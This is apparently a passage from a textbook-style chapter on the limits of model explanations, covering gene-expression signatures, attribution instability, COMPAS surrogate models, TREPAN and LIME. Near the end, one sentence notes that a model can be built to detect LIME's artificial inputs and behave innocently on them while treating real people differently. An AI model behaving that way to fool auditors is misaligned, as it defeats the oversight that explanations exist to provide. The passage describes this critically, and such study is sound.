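Ein-Dor and colleagues reanalyzed the same data with the same method, using 77 of the 78 training patients. Their filter left 5,852 genes. They built one score from the genes ranked 71 to 140, another from the next 70, and so on down the ranking. Seven of these scores predicted metastasis as well as the original score, including one built from the genes ranked 701 to 770, the furthest down the ranking of the seven.

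To check that this didn't depend on how the patients were divided, they drew 1,000 other training sets of 77. In over 70 per cent of them, at least one lower-ranked list did as well as that set's own top 70. The comparison is coarse because each test set had only 19 patients, so one extra mistake changes the error rate by about five percentage points. Anyone who tries many lists will also find some that match the best one by luck.

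The evidence about the ranking doesn't depend on those small test sets. When Ein-Dor and colleagues compared training sets that shared at least 58 of their 77 patients, the top-70 lists had an average of 33.7 genes in common. The overlap fell to 12.2 genes when they imitated independent groups by resampling the patients with replacement, so that the same patient could appear more than once.

The lists differ because many genes correlate with the outcome about equally well. Ein-Dor and colleagues found 1,234 genes that correlated with the outcome, of which they expected about 10 per cent to be false findings. With 77 patients, the random error in a correlation is about 0.1, which is half the width of the range of correlations from 0.3 to 0.5. The ranking therefore changes with a different group of patients, and a gene in the top 70 can drop several hundred places without any change in its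 biology.

The seven other lists also contained genes with plausible links to cancer. EZH2, ranked 92nd, makes cancers more aggressive. BIK, ranked 342nd, promotes cell death, and IL-6, ranked 502nd, helps tumour cells survive. A biologist could have written a persuasive account of any of these lists. Ein-Dor and colleagues concluded that a place on a predictive list doesn't show that a gene is important in the disease, and that researchers looking for drug targets should consider all the genes related to survival.

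Lists with different genes may still agree about the biology. In *Pathway analysis of gene signatures predicting metastasis of node-negative primary breast cancer*, Yu, Sieuwerts and colleagues (2007) built signatures from 500 resampled training sets and looked for pathways (groups of genes that work together) that the signatures had in common. In one major type of tumour, the pathways most strongly related to metastasis were cell death and cell division. Several of the researchers worked for Veridex, a company with its own signature, but their explanation for the different lists is reasonable. If ten genes all become more active when cells divide, signatures built from different samples will include different genes from the ten. However, any other pathway whose genes happen to become more active with cell division would also seem related to metastasis.

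### Random genes predict survival

Many cancer researchers had studied a mechanism in mice or cell cultures, derived a set of genes that responded to it, and shown that the set predicted survival in patients. They took this as evidence that the mechanism matters in human cancer. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested how strongly a significant association with survival supports that conclusion.

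Venet and colleagues began with three sets of genes unrelated to cancer. One came from the blood cells of people who had laughed after a meal, one from the brains of mice defeated in fights, and one from skin cells at different sites on the body. All three predicted survival in the group of 295 patients at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

They then drew sets of genes at random. They scored each set by its first principal component, the weighted sum of its genes that captures the most variation, and split the patients at the median score. At the 5 per cent significance level, 77 per cent of the random sets predicted survival, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance alone. Among random sets of more than 100 genes, over 90 per cent did.

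Finally, they compared each of 47 published signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. To pass, a signature had to predict survival better than 95 per cent of those sets. According to the abstract, 28 of the 47 failed, but the main text reports that 18 passed, which would leave 29 failures. Eleven signatures did worse than the median random set.

Most of these results come from differences in how fast the tumours grow. Fast-growing tumours tend to be more dangerous, and dividing cells switch thousands of genes on or off. Venet and colleagues measured growth using PCNA, a protein that cells need to copy their DNA. They found the 131 genes whose expression most closely followed that of PCNA in healthy tissues, and used the median expression of these genes as an index of growth. In the tumours, 58 per cent of all measured genes correlated with the index.

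A random set can pick up this signal because noise averages out. Suppose each gene has a correlation of only 0.2 with growth, and the genes are otherwise unrelated. If genes that fall with growth have their signs reversed, the average of *k* genes has a correlation with growth of

0.2√*k* / √(1 + 0.04(*k* − 1))

The correlation with growth is 0.2 for one gene, 0.54 for ten combined and 0.90 for 100 combined, so 100 arbitrarily chosen genes that are each weakly correlated with growth can together measure it well.

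Venet and colleagues tested this explanation by subtracting from each gene's expression level the part that the growth index could predict. Most published signatures then lost nearly all their ability to predict survival. When they shuffled the index among patients before subtracting it, the signatures still predicted survival, so the subtraction itself hadn't damaged the data. Deleting the known cell-division genes from a signature doesn't remove the growth signal, because thousands of other genes also carry it.

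*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, a defence of one signature, objects that the three unrelated sets separated the patients only weakly, with death rates 1.8 to 2.4 times as high in one group as in the other. It also points out that the tests counted a set as successful whether high expression went with good or bad survival, whereas a biological theory predicts a direction. Requiring a direction would halve the number of random successes, but it would also halve the 5 per cent expected by chance, so random sets would still succeed about 15 times as often as expected.

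The last objection is that the three sets were tested on only one group of patients. But Venet and colleagues repeated their main comparisons on a second group, and with relapse as well as death as the outcome. Each time, between 29 and 40 per cent of the published signatures beat 95 per cent of random sets. Venet and colleagues didn't claim that growth drives the disease, and they pointed out that immune genes carry separate information in some types of tumour. They also said that their results have no bearing on whether a signature is useful to doctors.

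### What the MINDACT trial tested

A score can be useful for guiding treatment even if nobody knows why it works. The MINDACT trial tested the use of the 70-gene score for this purpose. Between 2007 and 2011 it enrolled 6,693 women with early breast cancer and rated each woman's risk twice, once from clinical facts such as tumour size and grade, and once from the score. If the ratings agreed, her treatment was based on them. If they disagreed, she was randomly assigned to treatment based on one or the other.

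| Clinical risk | 70-gene risk | Patients | Chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 2,745 | No |
| Low | High | 592 | Random assignment |
| High | Low | 1,550 | Random assignment |
| High | High | 1,806 | Yes |

The main question concerned the 1,550 women with high clinical risk but low 70-gene risk. The investigators had decided in advance that, among those who went without chemotherapy, the share alive and free of distant metastases after five years had to be convincingly above 92 per cent. In 2016, they reported that this share was 94.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 92.5 to 96.2. It was 1.5 percentage points higher with chemotherapy.

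*How to Predict Metastasis in Luminal Breast Cancer?*, a review of such tests, concludes that about 46 per cent of the women at high clinical risk (the 1,550 out of 3,356) probably didn't need chemotherapy. It adds that women at low clinical risk did not benefit from chemotherapy even when their 70-gene risk was high. The score therefore helped identify women who could skip chemotherapy, but not additional women who should have it.

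A further report in 2021 had a median follow-up of 8.7 years. After eight years, 92.0 per cent of the women in the main group who were assigned to chemotherapy were alive without distant metastases, compared with 89.4 per cent of those assigned to no chemotherapy. Among women with the most common type of tumour, the difference was 5 percentage points for those aged 50 or under and 0.2 points for those over 50. The analysis by age was exploratory, and the investigators suggested that chemotherapy may help younger women by suppressing their ovaries. The age difference still matters for validating such a score, because the score estimates the risk of metastasis, while the decision depends on how much chemotherapy would reduce that risk. Testing the score's predictive accuracy could not have revealed the difference between age groups.

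The trial tested the whole procedure, from the measurement to the patient's survival, so it didn't matter why the score worked. Its result therefore can't show which of the 70 genes matter, or whether a simple measure of growth would have worked as well. A score made from random genes might have passed the same trial if it tracked growth closely enough.

The MINDACT result also applies only to the fixed version of the 70-gene score that the trial used. Haibe-Kains, Desmedt and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of prognostic gene expression signatures for breast cancer*, applied the 70-gene score and two other signatures to 198 patients who had received no drug treatment after surgery. All three gave the same rating for 135 patients (68 per cent), so the advice given to almost a third of the patients would have depended on the signature. A laboratory that refitted the 70-gene score to new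 patients could not assume that MINDACT had validated the new version, even if it was equally accurate on average.

### The Rashomon effect and permutation importance

Many models can predict about equally well while relying on different features. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. To make the idea precise, one can choose a tolerance, such as one percentage point of error, and check whether the models whose error is within that distance of the best model's rely on different features. *A robust prognostic signature for hormone-positive node-negative breast cancer* offers another example, with sets of 17 and eight genes that predict about as well as other tests and share no gene with MammaPrint.

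Under the Rashomon effect, an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model and still mislead someone who wants to learn about the disease, because an equally good model would have a different explanation. Permutation importance, a common way to rank features, can mislead in this way.

1. Measure the model's error on held-out cases.
2. Shuffle one feature's values among those cases and leave everything else alone.
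3. Measure the error again. The increase is the feature's importance.
4. Restore the feature, repeat with several other shuffles, and average the results. Then move on to the next feature.

Suppose genes A and B always have the same expression, measured in standard deviations from the average, and the outcome is exactly twice that value. Three models predict the outcome perfectly. The table shows how much each model's mean squared error rises after shuffling.

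| Model | A shuffled | B shuffled | Both shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2A | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 2B | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| A + B | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The first two models give opposite rankings. In the third, both genes look unimportant because each scores only a quarter of their joint score. If *k* identical genes contribute equally, each scores 8/*k*², so 100 genes would each score 0.0008, although together they determine the outcome completely.

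Shuffling also creates unrealistic inputs. Suppose the two genes' activity levels are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. The levels differ by more than 1.4 standard deviations in fewer than two in 1,000 real patients, but in about a third of cases after one gene is shuffled. As with marginal Shapley values, the score then depends heavily on the model's predictions for cases outside the data, here tumours in which one growth gene is very active and the other is not.

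One remedy is to shuffle a gene only among patients who are similar in their other genes. This avoids most of the unrealistic cases, but it measures what the gene adds to the others, which is close to nothing when the gene has many near-copies. Shuffling the whole group together, as in the last column of the table, keeps the correlations inside the group and gives the same result for all three models. It creates unrealistic inputs only where the group is correlated with features outside it.

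### No stable ranking from a single model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that no improvement in attribution methods can remove the problem. Their work is a preprint from May 2026 that has not been peer reviewed. They define three properties that one would want in a ranking of features by importance:

- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another only when the model in question gives the first a higher attribution.
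- It is stable if it stays the same when someone retrains the model, for example with a different random seed.
- It is complete if it ranks every pair of features, with no ties.

Their theorem states that no ranking can have all three properties when features are collinear. The proof assumes what they call the Rashomon property, which means that for two collinear features A and B, A has the higher attribution in one near-optimal model and B has the higher attribution in another. Suppose a ranking has all three properties. Because it is complete, it ranks one feature above the other, say A above B. Because it is stable, it keeps that order for both models. But B has the higher attribution in the second model, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model. If it ranks B above A instead, it isn't faithful to the first model.

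The proof is sound, but the premise already contains most of the conclusion, as the authors more or less acknowledge when they call the proof deliberately simple. Its practical importance depends on how often the premise holds. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable attributions in 68 per cent of them. They regard this as a lower bound, because the survey had only a 32 per cent chance of detecting instability at their 10 per cent threshold. In the preprint's introduction, the finding is that the most important feature changed after retraining, but the abstract mentions only unstable attributions, which could mean the much smaller problem of two minor features swapping places.

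Other results in the preprint depend on further assumptions. For gradient boosting, the procedure behind the hospital models, Caraker and colleagues derive that a model exaggerates one of two equivalent features by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the factor is about 5.3. The derivation assumes, among other things, that a feature's attribution is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it, which is only approximately true. They later adjust the formula to fit their experiments. The preprint uses 16 axioms in total, but the main theorem needs none beyond its premise. They verified 305 theorems with Lean, a program that checks proofs. This confirms that the conclusions follow from the axioms, but not that real models satisfy them.

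Like Sarpong and Commey, Caraker and colleagues misread the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, taking it to rule out methods that are both complete and linear in the theorem's sense.

Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models with different seeds, computing the average absolute SHAP score of each feature in each model, and averaging over the models. To decide whether the order of two features is real, one divides the average gap between their scores by its standard error. If the result is below 1.96, the features count as tied. The number of models needed is about

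2.71 × σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the true gap between the two features and σ is how much the gap varies from model to model. If the gap is half as large as the variation, 11 models are enough. If it is a tenth as large, the analyst needs 271. For two equivalent features the gap is zero, so no number of models can separate them.

The preprint's claim that 25 models reduce reversals to below 1 per cent therefore can't hold for every pair. If the variation is normally distributed, the average over 25 models still puts a pair in the wrong order about 31 per cent of the time when the gap is a tenth of the variation. Such pairs have to be reported as ties because the data can't establish their order. In gene data, this could mean ties among hundreds of genes.

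The average describes a collection of models, which is a drawback when only one of them makes the decisions. Caraker and colleagues describe a credit model whose main factor alternates between income and the debt-to-income ratio across 20 retrainings, and they call the reason in a refusal notice a coin flip. But an applicant is entitled to the factors in the model that scored her, and an explanation of that model can be entirely correct. The instability is a good reason to doubt that income is the main cause of default, but it is a reason to doubt the notice only if the lender uses the notice to make claims about the world, or if the lender replaces the model and the applicant asks again.

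### Averaging explanations of gene expression

In *Understanding Biomedical Machine Learning Models*, Janizek (2022) tested whether averaging brings explanations closer to the truth for gene data. Nobody knows which genes should score highly in real tumours, so he and his co-workers created 240 synthetic datasets in which they knew which features determined the outcome. Existing attribution methods did poorly when genes were correlated and effects were non-linear, as is typical in biology. Explaining a group of models together instead of a single model improved the results.

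Their method, EXPRESS, trains several types of model, chooses the type that predicts best, and computes Shapley values for an ensemble of that type. They applied it to laboratory tests of 133 combinations of 46 cancer drugs on tumour samples from 285 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. The most notable pattern they found in the combinations that worked well together was a group of genes related to how blood cells mature.

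Averaging cancels out chance differences between training runs, such as which of two similar genes a model happened to use, but it can't remove anything that all the models have in common. If Janizek had trained 100 models on the breast cancer data, all of them would probably have relied on the growth signal, and the average would have given high scores to genes that merely rise and fall with growth. A stable explanation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is sound. Venet and colleagues' comparison with random genes and their subtraction of the growth index can both detect this problem, but both require someone to suspect what the shared signal might be.

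### Treating the genes as one feature

Grouping goes further than averaging because it does not assess genes individually. In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compute Shapley values by treating all gene measurements as one player, alongside players such as age, sex and tumour stage. The number of subsets then depends on the handful of players rather than the thousands of genes.

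Researchers often judge whether gene data are worth having by fitting a model with clinical variables, adding the genes, and measuring how much the predictions improve. The improvement is often disappointing, but this comparison can understate the genes' effect. If the genes influence the stage of the tumour, and the stage influences survival, the clinical model already includes much of that effect.

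In the invented example below, the numbers are the percentage of the variation in survival that each set of features explains.

| Features known | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Genes | 20 |
| Stage | 30 |
| Age | 5 |
| Genes and stage | 32 |
| Genes and age | 25 |
| Stage and age | 35 |
| All three | 37 |

Adding the genes last raises the figure from 35 to 37, so they seem to be worth 2 points. The ordinary Shapley value averages what each feature adds over all orders. The genes add 20 points when they come before the stage and 2 when they come after it, so they get 11 points, the stage gets 21 and age gets 5.

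van de Wiel and colleagues instead use the asymmetric Shapley value, which counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If genes must precede stage, three of the six orders remain: genes, stage, age; genes, age, stage; and age, genes, stage. The genes add 20 points in all three, so their score is 20, while the stage gets 12 and age still gets 5. All three methods use the same model and the same data, but the importance of the genes is 2, 11 or 20 points depending on the question. A researcher deciding whether to pay for a gene test on patients whose stage is already known should look at the 2. The 20 is relevant to someone who wants to know how much the genes contribute by every route, including through the stage.

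The asymmetric value gives up symmetry, one of the four conditions that made the Shapley value unique, and relies instead on an assumption about cause and effect. Van de Wiel and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that genetic changes are often thought to lie close to the root of a disease. Their main example, a dataset of 845 patients with colorectal cancer, uses gene expression measured in tumours. The assumption is less certain for gene expression than for inherited mutations, because a tumour's expression pattern may partly result from how far the disease has advanced. If so, some of the credit that the method transfers from the stage to the genes belongs to the stage, and we can't tell from the scores how much.

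## Approximating the COMPAS risk score with simpler models

COMPAS is commercial software that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It uses the defendant's answers and criminal record to produce scores from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported in 2016 that the company behind it, Northpointe (later equivant), derived the scores from 137 questions and kept the calculations secret. Outsiders who wanted to check COMPAS had neither the formula nor all of the inputs, unlike the cancer researchers, who could refit the gene signatures because they had the data and knew the method.

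Someone who can see only a model's inputs and outputs can still fit a surrogate to it. A global surrogate imitates the model across all cases:

1. Collect cases, with their inputs and the scores that the model gave them.
2. Fit a simple model, such as a short formula or a small decision tree, that predicts the score (and not whether the person reoffended).
3. Measure on held-out cases how closely the simple model reproduces the scores. This is its fidelity.
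4. Read the simple model as an account of the complex one.

For a numerical score, the usual measure of fidelity is

R² = 1 − Σ(surrogate − score)² / Σ(score − average score)²

A value of 1 means the surrogate copies the model perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than giving everyone the average score. If the model sorts people into categories, fidelity is the share of cases on which the two models agree. With COMPAS, most of the problems came from the fourth step.

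### ProPublica's regression

ProPublica, an American news organisation, obtained COMPAS scores through a public records request to Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to data on 6,172 defendants to predict whether each had a medium or high score (5 to 10) instead of a low one. These are the regression's main coefficients, in log-odds.

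| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Under 25 (compared with 25 to 45) | +1.308 |
| Over 45 (compared with 25 to 45) | −1.356 |
| Reoffended in the next two years | +0.686 |
| Black (compared with white) | +0.477 |
| Misdemeanour (compared with felony) | −0.311 |
| Each prior offence | +0.269 |
| Female | +0.221 |

ProPublica concluded that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after allowing for the other features. That figure fits one kind of defendant, a man between 25 and 45 with no prior offences, a felony charge and no later offence. The regression gives him a 17.9 per cent chance of a medium or high score if he is white and a 25.9 per cent chance if he is Black. If he is instead under 25 with five prior offences, the chances are 75.5 and 83.3 per cent, so a Black man is only 10 per cent more likely than a white man to get such a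 score.

The third row of the table, later reoffending, shows why these coefficients shouldn't be read as parts of the COMPAS formula. ProPublica included later reoffending so that it could compare defendants who turned out to be equally risky. COMPAS can't have used it, because it hadn't happened yet, but its coefficient is larger than the one for race. People who go on to reoffend probably differ in ways that COMPAS measured and the regression didn't, such as their work history, so later reoffending stands in for those inputs. Race could get its coefficient in the same way. The regression describes a difference in scores between Black and white defendants who are alike on the listed features, but it doesn't show that COMPAS uses race.

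### The curve for age

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argued that ProPublica's regression also had the wrong form. They started from the vendor's guide for practitioners, which gives the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum without revealing the weights:

violent score = −*w*₁ × age − *w*₂ × age at first arrest + *w*₃ × history of violence + *w*₄ × vocation and education + *w*₅ × history of noncompliance

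The last three inputs are subscales that each combine several questionnaire items. Only the two ages can lower the score. At any age, the lowest possible score therefore belongs to someone who has just been arrested for the first time and has the lowest value on every subscale. If the data include such a person at every age, and the formula is right, the lowest score at each age should lie on a straight line.

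In Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction of COMPAS for Broward County, the risk scores fall with age, but more slowly at older ages. Each extra year lowers the violent score by 0.205 points up to about age 22, but by 0.026 points after about 48. These are raw points, before the software converts them to the scale from 1 to 10. For the general score, which covers all types of crime, the yearly drop shrinks from 0.056 to 0.021.

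ProPublica's regression treated everyone between 25 and 45 as the same age. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Both ages fall in the same band, but they are 0.34 points apart on the curve for the general score. Because the regression can't attribute that gap to age, it attributes some of it to any feature correlated with being younger, including race.

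Using the lowest scores was a clever way to handle missing inputs. The average score at age 20 would include the effect of other factors, such as having little work experience. The lowest score doesn't, provided that the missing inputs can only add points and that some 20-year-olds get none from them. But Rudin and colleagues had none of the 12 items on vocation and education, so they couldn't check this. If hardly any 19-year-olds have the best value for work and education, the lowest scores at age 19 will be too high, and part of the curve will reflect work and education instead of age. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the company can verify their reconstruction.

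They then subtracted the age curve and used four kinds of model to predict the rest of each score, with and without race. For the general score, adding race reduced the typical error by only 2 to 3 per cent (from 0.573 to 0.562 in the linear model). They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

This small drop in overall error doesn't prove that the difference between groups is small. In a linear model, a yes-or-no feature with coefficient β can reduce the mean squared error by at most β²/4. Here the reduction is 0.573² − 0.562² = 0.0125, so if race enters as a single yes-or-no feature, β must be at least about 0.22. Being four years younger adds about that much to a young adult's general score. Race may again be a proxy for something COMPAS did measure, such as employment.

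### How the vendor replied

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for the company in the same journal. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote them as calling the guide's formula "clearly informal" and saying that transformations of variables were beyond the guide's scope. These statements suggest, but do not confirm, that COMPAS transforms age and that the published formula was misleading.

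The company also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. Rudin and colleagues had reported that the general score depended surprisingly little on criminal history. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, the lowest scores showed a clearer relationship with criminal history. The earlier finding may have come partly from measuring the wrong input, which is a risk for any surrogate that outsiders build from public records.

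The most basic correction was to the number of inputs. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018) says that most of the 137 items assess a person's needs, and that the risk assessment has only six inputs. The rejoinder accepts that at most 26 of the 137 items feed the violent score. The two counts differ mainly because a subscale combines several items into one input. On either count, a reviewer who judged all 137 effects one by one would have spent most of the time on items the score does not use.

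### A close copy with the wrong inputs

Suppose a secret score depends only on age, with 10 points at age 20, 6 at 30 and 4 at 40. An outsider has the scores of 200 people in two groups.

| Age | Secret score | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 6 | 40 | 10 |
| 40 | 4 | 10 | 40 |

The outsider fits a surrogate with one effect for being under 25 and another for belonging to group A. The average score is 7.8 in group A and 7.2 in group B, and both groups have the same number of people under 25, so the surrogate adds 0.6 points for group A. It fits well, with an R² of 0.94, but the secret score doesn't use the group. Without the group, the surrogate's R² is still 0.93. With a separate effect for each of the three ages, its R² is 1 and the group effect disappears.

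A surrogate with the right form can also misdescribe a score if it lacks an input the score uses. Suppose a secret score measures only trouble finding work, and an outsider knows only how young each person is. If youth and trouble finding work have a correlation of 0.9 and the same spread, the best surrogate multiplies youth by 0.9 and has an R² of 0.81. It describes a score based entirely on youth, even though the secret score doesn't use youth at all.

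Other surrogates for COMPAS face the same objection. *Breaking open the "black box"* (Prison Policy Initiative, 2018) reports that Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin attributed roughly 60 per cent of the violent score to age. Rudin and colleagues reply that age may have been a proxy for survey answers that outsiders don't have, and they say the same of an additive model that Tan, Caruana and others fitted to the scores. A closer fit can't answer the objection, because a good proxy also improves the fit. Anyone able to run COMPAS could settle the question by changing one input and keeping the rest the same, as a lender can with the age of an applicant's car, but the outsiders had only a fixed set of past scores.

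### Two features in place of the questionnaire

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, fitted a linear model to predict who would reoffend, rather than to copy COMPAS. They found that two features were enough to do about as well as COMPAS. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Court Software No Better Than Mechanical Turk at Predicting Repeat Crime*, the two were age and the total number of prior convictions. COMPAS predicted correctly for 65.2 per cent of defendants. Untrained people whom the researchers recruited online, and who saw only a few facts about each defendant, predicted correctly for 67 per cent.

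equivant objected that the researchers had probably developed and tested the two-feature model on the same sample, which tends to exaggerate accuracy. That effect would be tiny here, because the model has only three numbers to fit and the data cover thousands of defendants. The company's other complaint, that nobody had tested the model on an independent sample, is more serious. A formula that works in Broward County could fail in a place with different policing or a different mix of ages.

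The comparison with untrained people has held up less well. In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got nearly identical results, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets.

A model can be as accurate as COMPAS without making the same predictions. Two models that each classify 65 per cent of defendants correctly could agree on as few as 30 per cent of them, if they never misclassified the same person. The two-feature model therefore can't explain why COMPAS gave someone a high score, but its similar accuracy is a reason to question whether courts need a secret formula.

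### Replacing the model

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that institutions should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. A surrogate that always agrees with the opaque model can replace it, but one that sometimes disagrees is wrong about how the model handled those cases, and the people affected may not know that theirs is one of them.

Rudin and colleagues cite several comparisons in which readable models predicted reoffending as accurately as opaque ones. One program produced a one-sentence rule that predicts an arrest if the defendant is a man of 19 or 20, or is 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. They don't recommend this rule, but they point out that anyone can criticise it. For example, it predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 23-year-old with three prior offences.

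Short formulas also leave less room for clerical mistakes. Glenn Rodríguez noticed an error on his COMPAS form only after a board had refused him parole, and he couldn't show that it had affected his score because the calculation was secret. Rudin and colleagues warn that, with more than 100 questions, an error rate of 1 per cent could put multiple wrong entries on almost every form. This is an overstatement, because if errors are independent, 40 per cent of forms with 137 items would contain more than one error, and 75 per cent would contain at least one. Only 23 per cent would have an error among the 26 items used to calculate the violent score. With a two-feature model, 2 per cent would have an error in the items used.

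They also list people with very long records and very low scores, including one with 22 arrests, 40 charges and a violent score of 1. On their reading of the formula, such scores should be impossible unless someone entered the data wrongly or left something out. They can't confirm this from outside, but a defence lawyer or a prosecutor could check it in minutes if the formula were published.

One objection is that companies won't invest in better models unless they can keep them secret. Rudin and colleagues answer that academics have built equally accurate models at no cost to the courts. This is convincing for reoffending, where age and past offences provide much of the available information. It doesn't necessarily apply to X-rays or speech, where nobody can write down a short list of meaningful features. Replacing an opaque model also does nothing for people it has already scored, and an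 auditor who has to explain those decisions still needs an account of the model used to make them.

A readable model can still be unfair or unsound. ProPublica's other main finding, which didn't rely on a surrogate, was that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45 per cent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. Rudin and colleagues tried a rule that predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. It also wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white defendants, by about 10 percentage points, because Black defendants tended to be younger. The abstract of their article says that this rule is as "unfair" as COMPAS, but the gap for COMPAS in ProPublica's figures is about 21 points, and their main text says that COMPAS seems worse. The simple rule makes the argument clearer, since everyone can see that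 the dispute is about age.

Showing people a model's formula also doesn't guarantee that they will use it well. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model's worst mistake less than people who didn't see them.

### Copying a model with a decision tree

Analysts who can run the opaque model themselves can test it on invented cases as well as past ones. In the mid-1990s, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik did this with TREPAN, a program that extracts a decision tree from a neural network. An ordinary tree has less data for each new split as it grows, because every split divides the training cases further. At each new split, TREPAN generates artificial cases that meet all the conditions so far and runs them through the network to get their classifications. Even the lowest splits can therefore be based on plenty of examples. Each path from the top of the tree to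 a leaf becomes an if-then rule.

Decision trees are poorly suited to representing models that add up many small effects. Consider a rule that flags a person who has at least 11 of 21 yes-or-no risk factors. The rule can be stated in one sentence, but a tree that reproduces it exactly needs 705,432 leaves, one for each sequence of answers that can settle the result. A small tree would have to ignore most of the factors. A reader might then conclude that the model relies on a few important factors, when the tree shows only a few because its size was limited.

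In *Interpreting Black-box Machine Learning Models for High Dimensional Datasets* (2022), Karim, Shajalal and colleagues keep their trees readable by choosing a few features first. They train a neural network on all the features and rank them by the weights the network learns to place on them. To check the top features, they change each one and measure how much the error rises. They then fit trees to those features alone and turn the paths into rules. Their four datasets have between 54 and 20,531 features, and the largest records gene activity in 33 types of tumour.

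Single decision trees reached a fidelity of 86 to 91 per cent. Combinations of many trees reached 89 to 94 per cent, but they are hardly easier to read than the network. Even a single tree needs at least 33 leaves to predict every type of tumour.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because Karim and colleagues trained the trees on the correct answers rather than on the network's predictions. The trees are therefore separate small models that share a shortlist of features with the network. Two models that are each right in 93 of 100 cases must agree in at least 86, whatever features they use, so much of the measured fidelity could come from accuracy alone. As with the breast cancer signatures, a tree could also match the network's predictions on most tumours while using different genes. Karim and colleagues warn that a surrogate may fail to capture a complex model and lead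 users in fields such as health care to wrong conclusions.

More recent results, such as GPT-6 Astra's faithful but very long summaries of the stroke models, suggest that faithful summaries are now easier to produce than short ones.

### Explaining one prediction with LIME

If no small model can copy a large one everywhere, it may still be possible to copy it near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the best-known method for this, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), in 2016. For data in a table, it usually works as follows:

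1. Take the case *x* that needs an explanation.
2. Generate a few thousand artificial cases *z*, drawing each feature separately from its range of values in the training data.
3. Run the opaque model *f* on every artificial case.
4. Give each one a weight of exp(−*d*²/σ²), where *d* is its distance from *x* and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. Nearby cases count most.
5. Fit a linear model *g* that uses only a few features, choosing the coefficients that minimise Σ weight(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]².
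6. Report the coefficients of *g* as the explanation.

KernelSHAP follows nearly the same recipe, with weights that produce Shapley values instead.

A linear model of five features can describe a complicated model well over a short distance, just as a straight line can follow a short stretch of a curve, but the user has to decide how short. For a defendant aged 20, the violent-score curve from the reconstruction of COMPAS falls by 0.205 points a year within a year of her age. A line fitted to ages spread evenly from 18 to 60 falls by only about 0.05 points a year. LIME could report either figure, or anything between them, depending on σ. The steeper slope describes the curve near her own age, but a reader who sees only the coefficient can't tell which neighbourhood produced it.

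Like marginal Shapley values and permutation importance, LIME relies on unrealistic inputs. Because it draws each feature separately, it can create a defendant who is 19 now and was first arrested at 35. With hundreds of overlapping features, nearly every artificial case will contain some impossible combination.

Having many features also makes it hard to say which artificial cases are close. The figures below are for 5,000 artificial cases whose features are independent, normally distributed and measured in standard deviations.

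| Number of features | Average distance from *x* | Distance of the nearest case |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 3 | About 0.5 |
| 10,000 | About 141 | About 138 |

With five features, the nearest artificial case is six times closer than the average one, so it makes sense to give it more weight, but with 10,000 features it is only about 2 per cent closer. Changing the width σ doesn't help much. If σ is 141, the nearest case gets only about 5 per cent more weight than a case at the average distance, so the supposedly local surrogate that LIME fits is actually global. If σ is 5, a handful of cases get nearly all the weight, which is too few to estimate thousands of slopes. A width of about 20 avoids both extremes, but the nearest case is still at a distance of 138 from the one being explained.

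Because the artificial cases are random, a second run can give a different explanation of the same prediction. Suppose two independent features have true slopes of 0.10 and 0.09, and the features left out of the short linear model together add noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 5,000 equally weighted cases, each estimated slope has a standard error of about 0.014, and LIME puts the two features in the wrong order in 31 per cent of runs. If the weighting reduces the information to that of 500 equally weighted cases, the figure rises to 44 per cent. More features make this worse, because a short explanation leaves more of them out and there are more candidates for its few places.

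An analyst can reduce the randomness in LIME's explanations by generating more artificial cases, and can repeat the procedure with several kernel widths to see which coefficients persist. Neither step makes the artificial cases realistic. Someone can also build a model that recognises artificial cases and behaves harmlessly on them, so that LIME's explanation looks innocent even though the model behaves differently on real people.

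LIME can report how well its linear model fits the weighted artificial cases, and a low value is a good reason to discard the explanation. But a high value shows only that the model fits those cases, some of which are impossible, such as a 19-year-old first arrested at 35. To test whether the explanation holds for real people, the analyst has to find real defendants similar to the one being scored and compare the linear model's predictions for them with the opaque model's. With hundreds of features, there may be no defendants similar enough.

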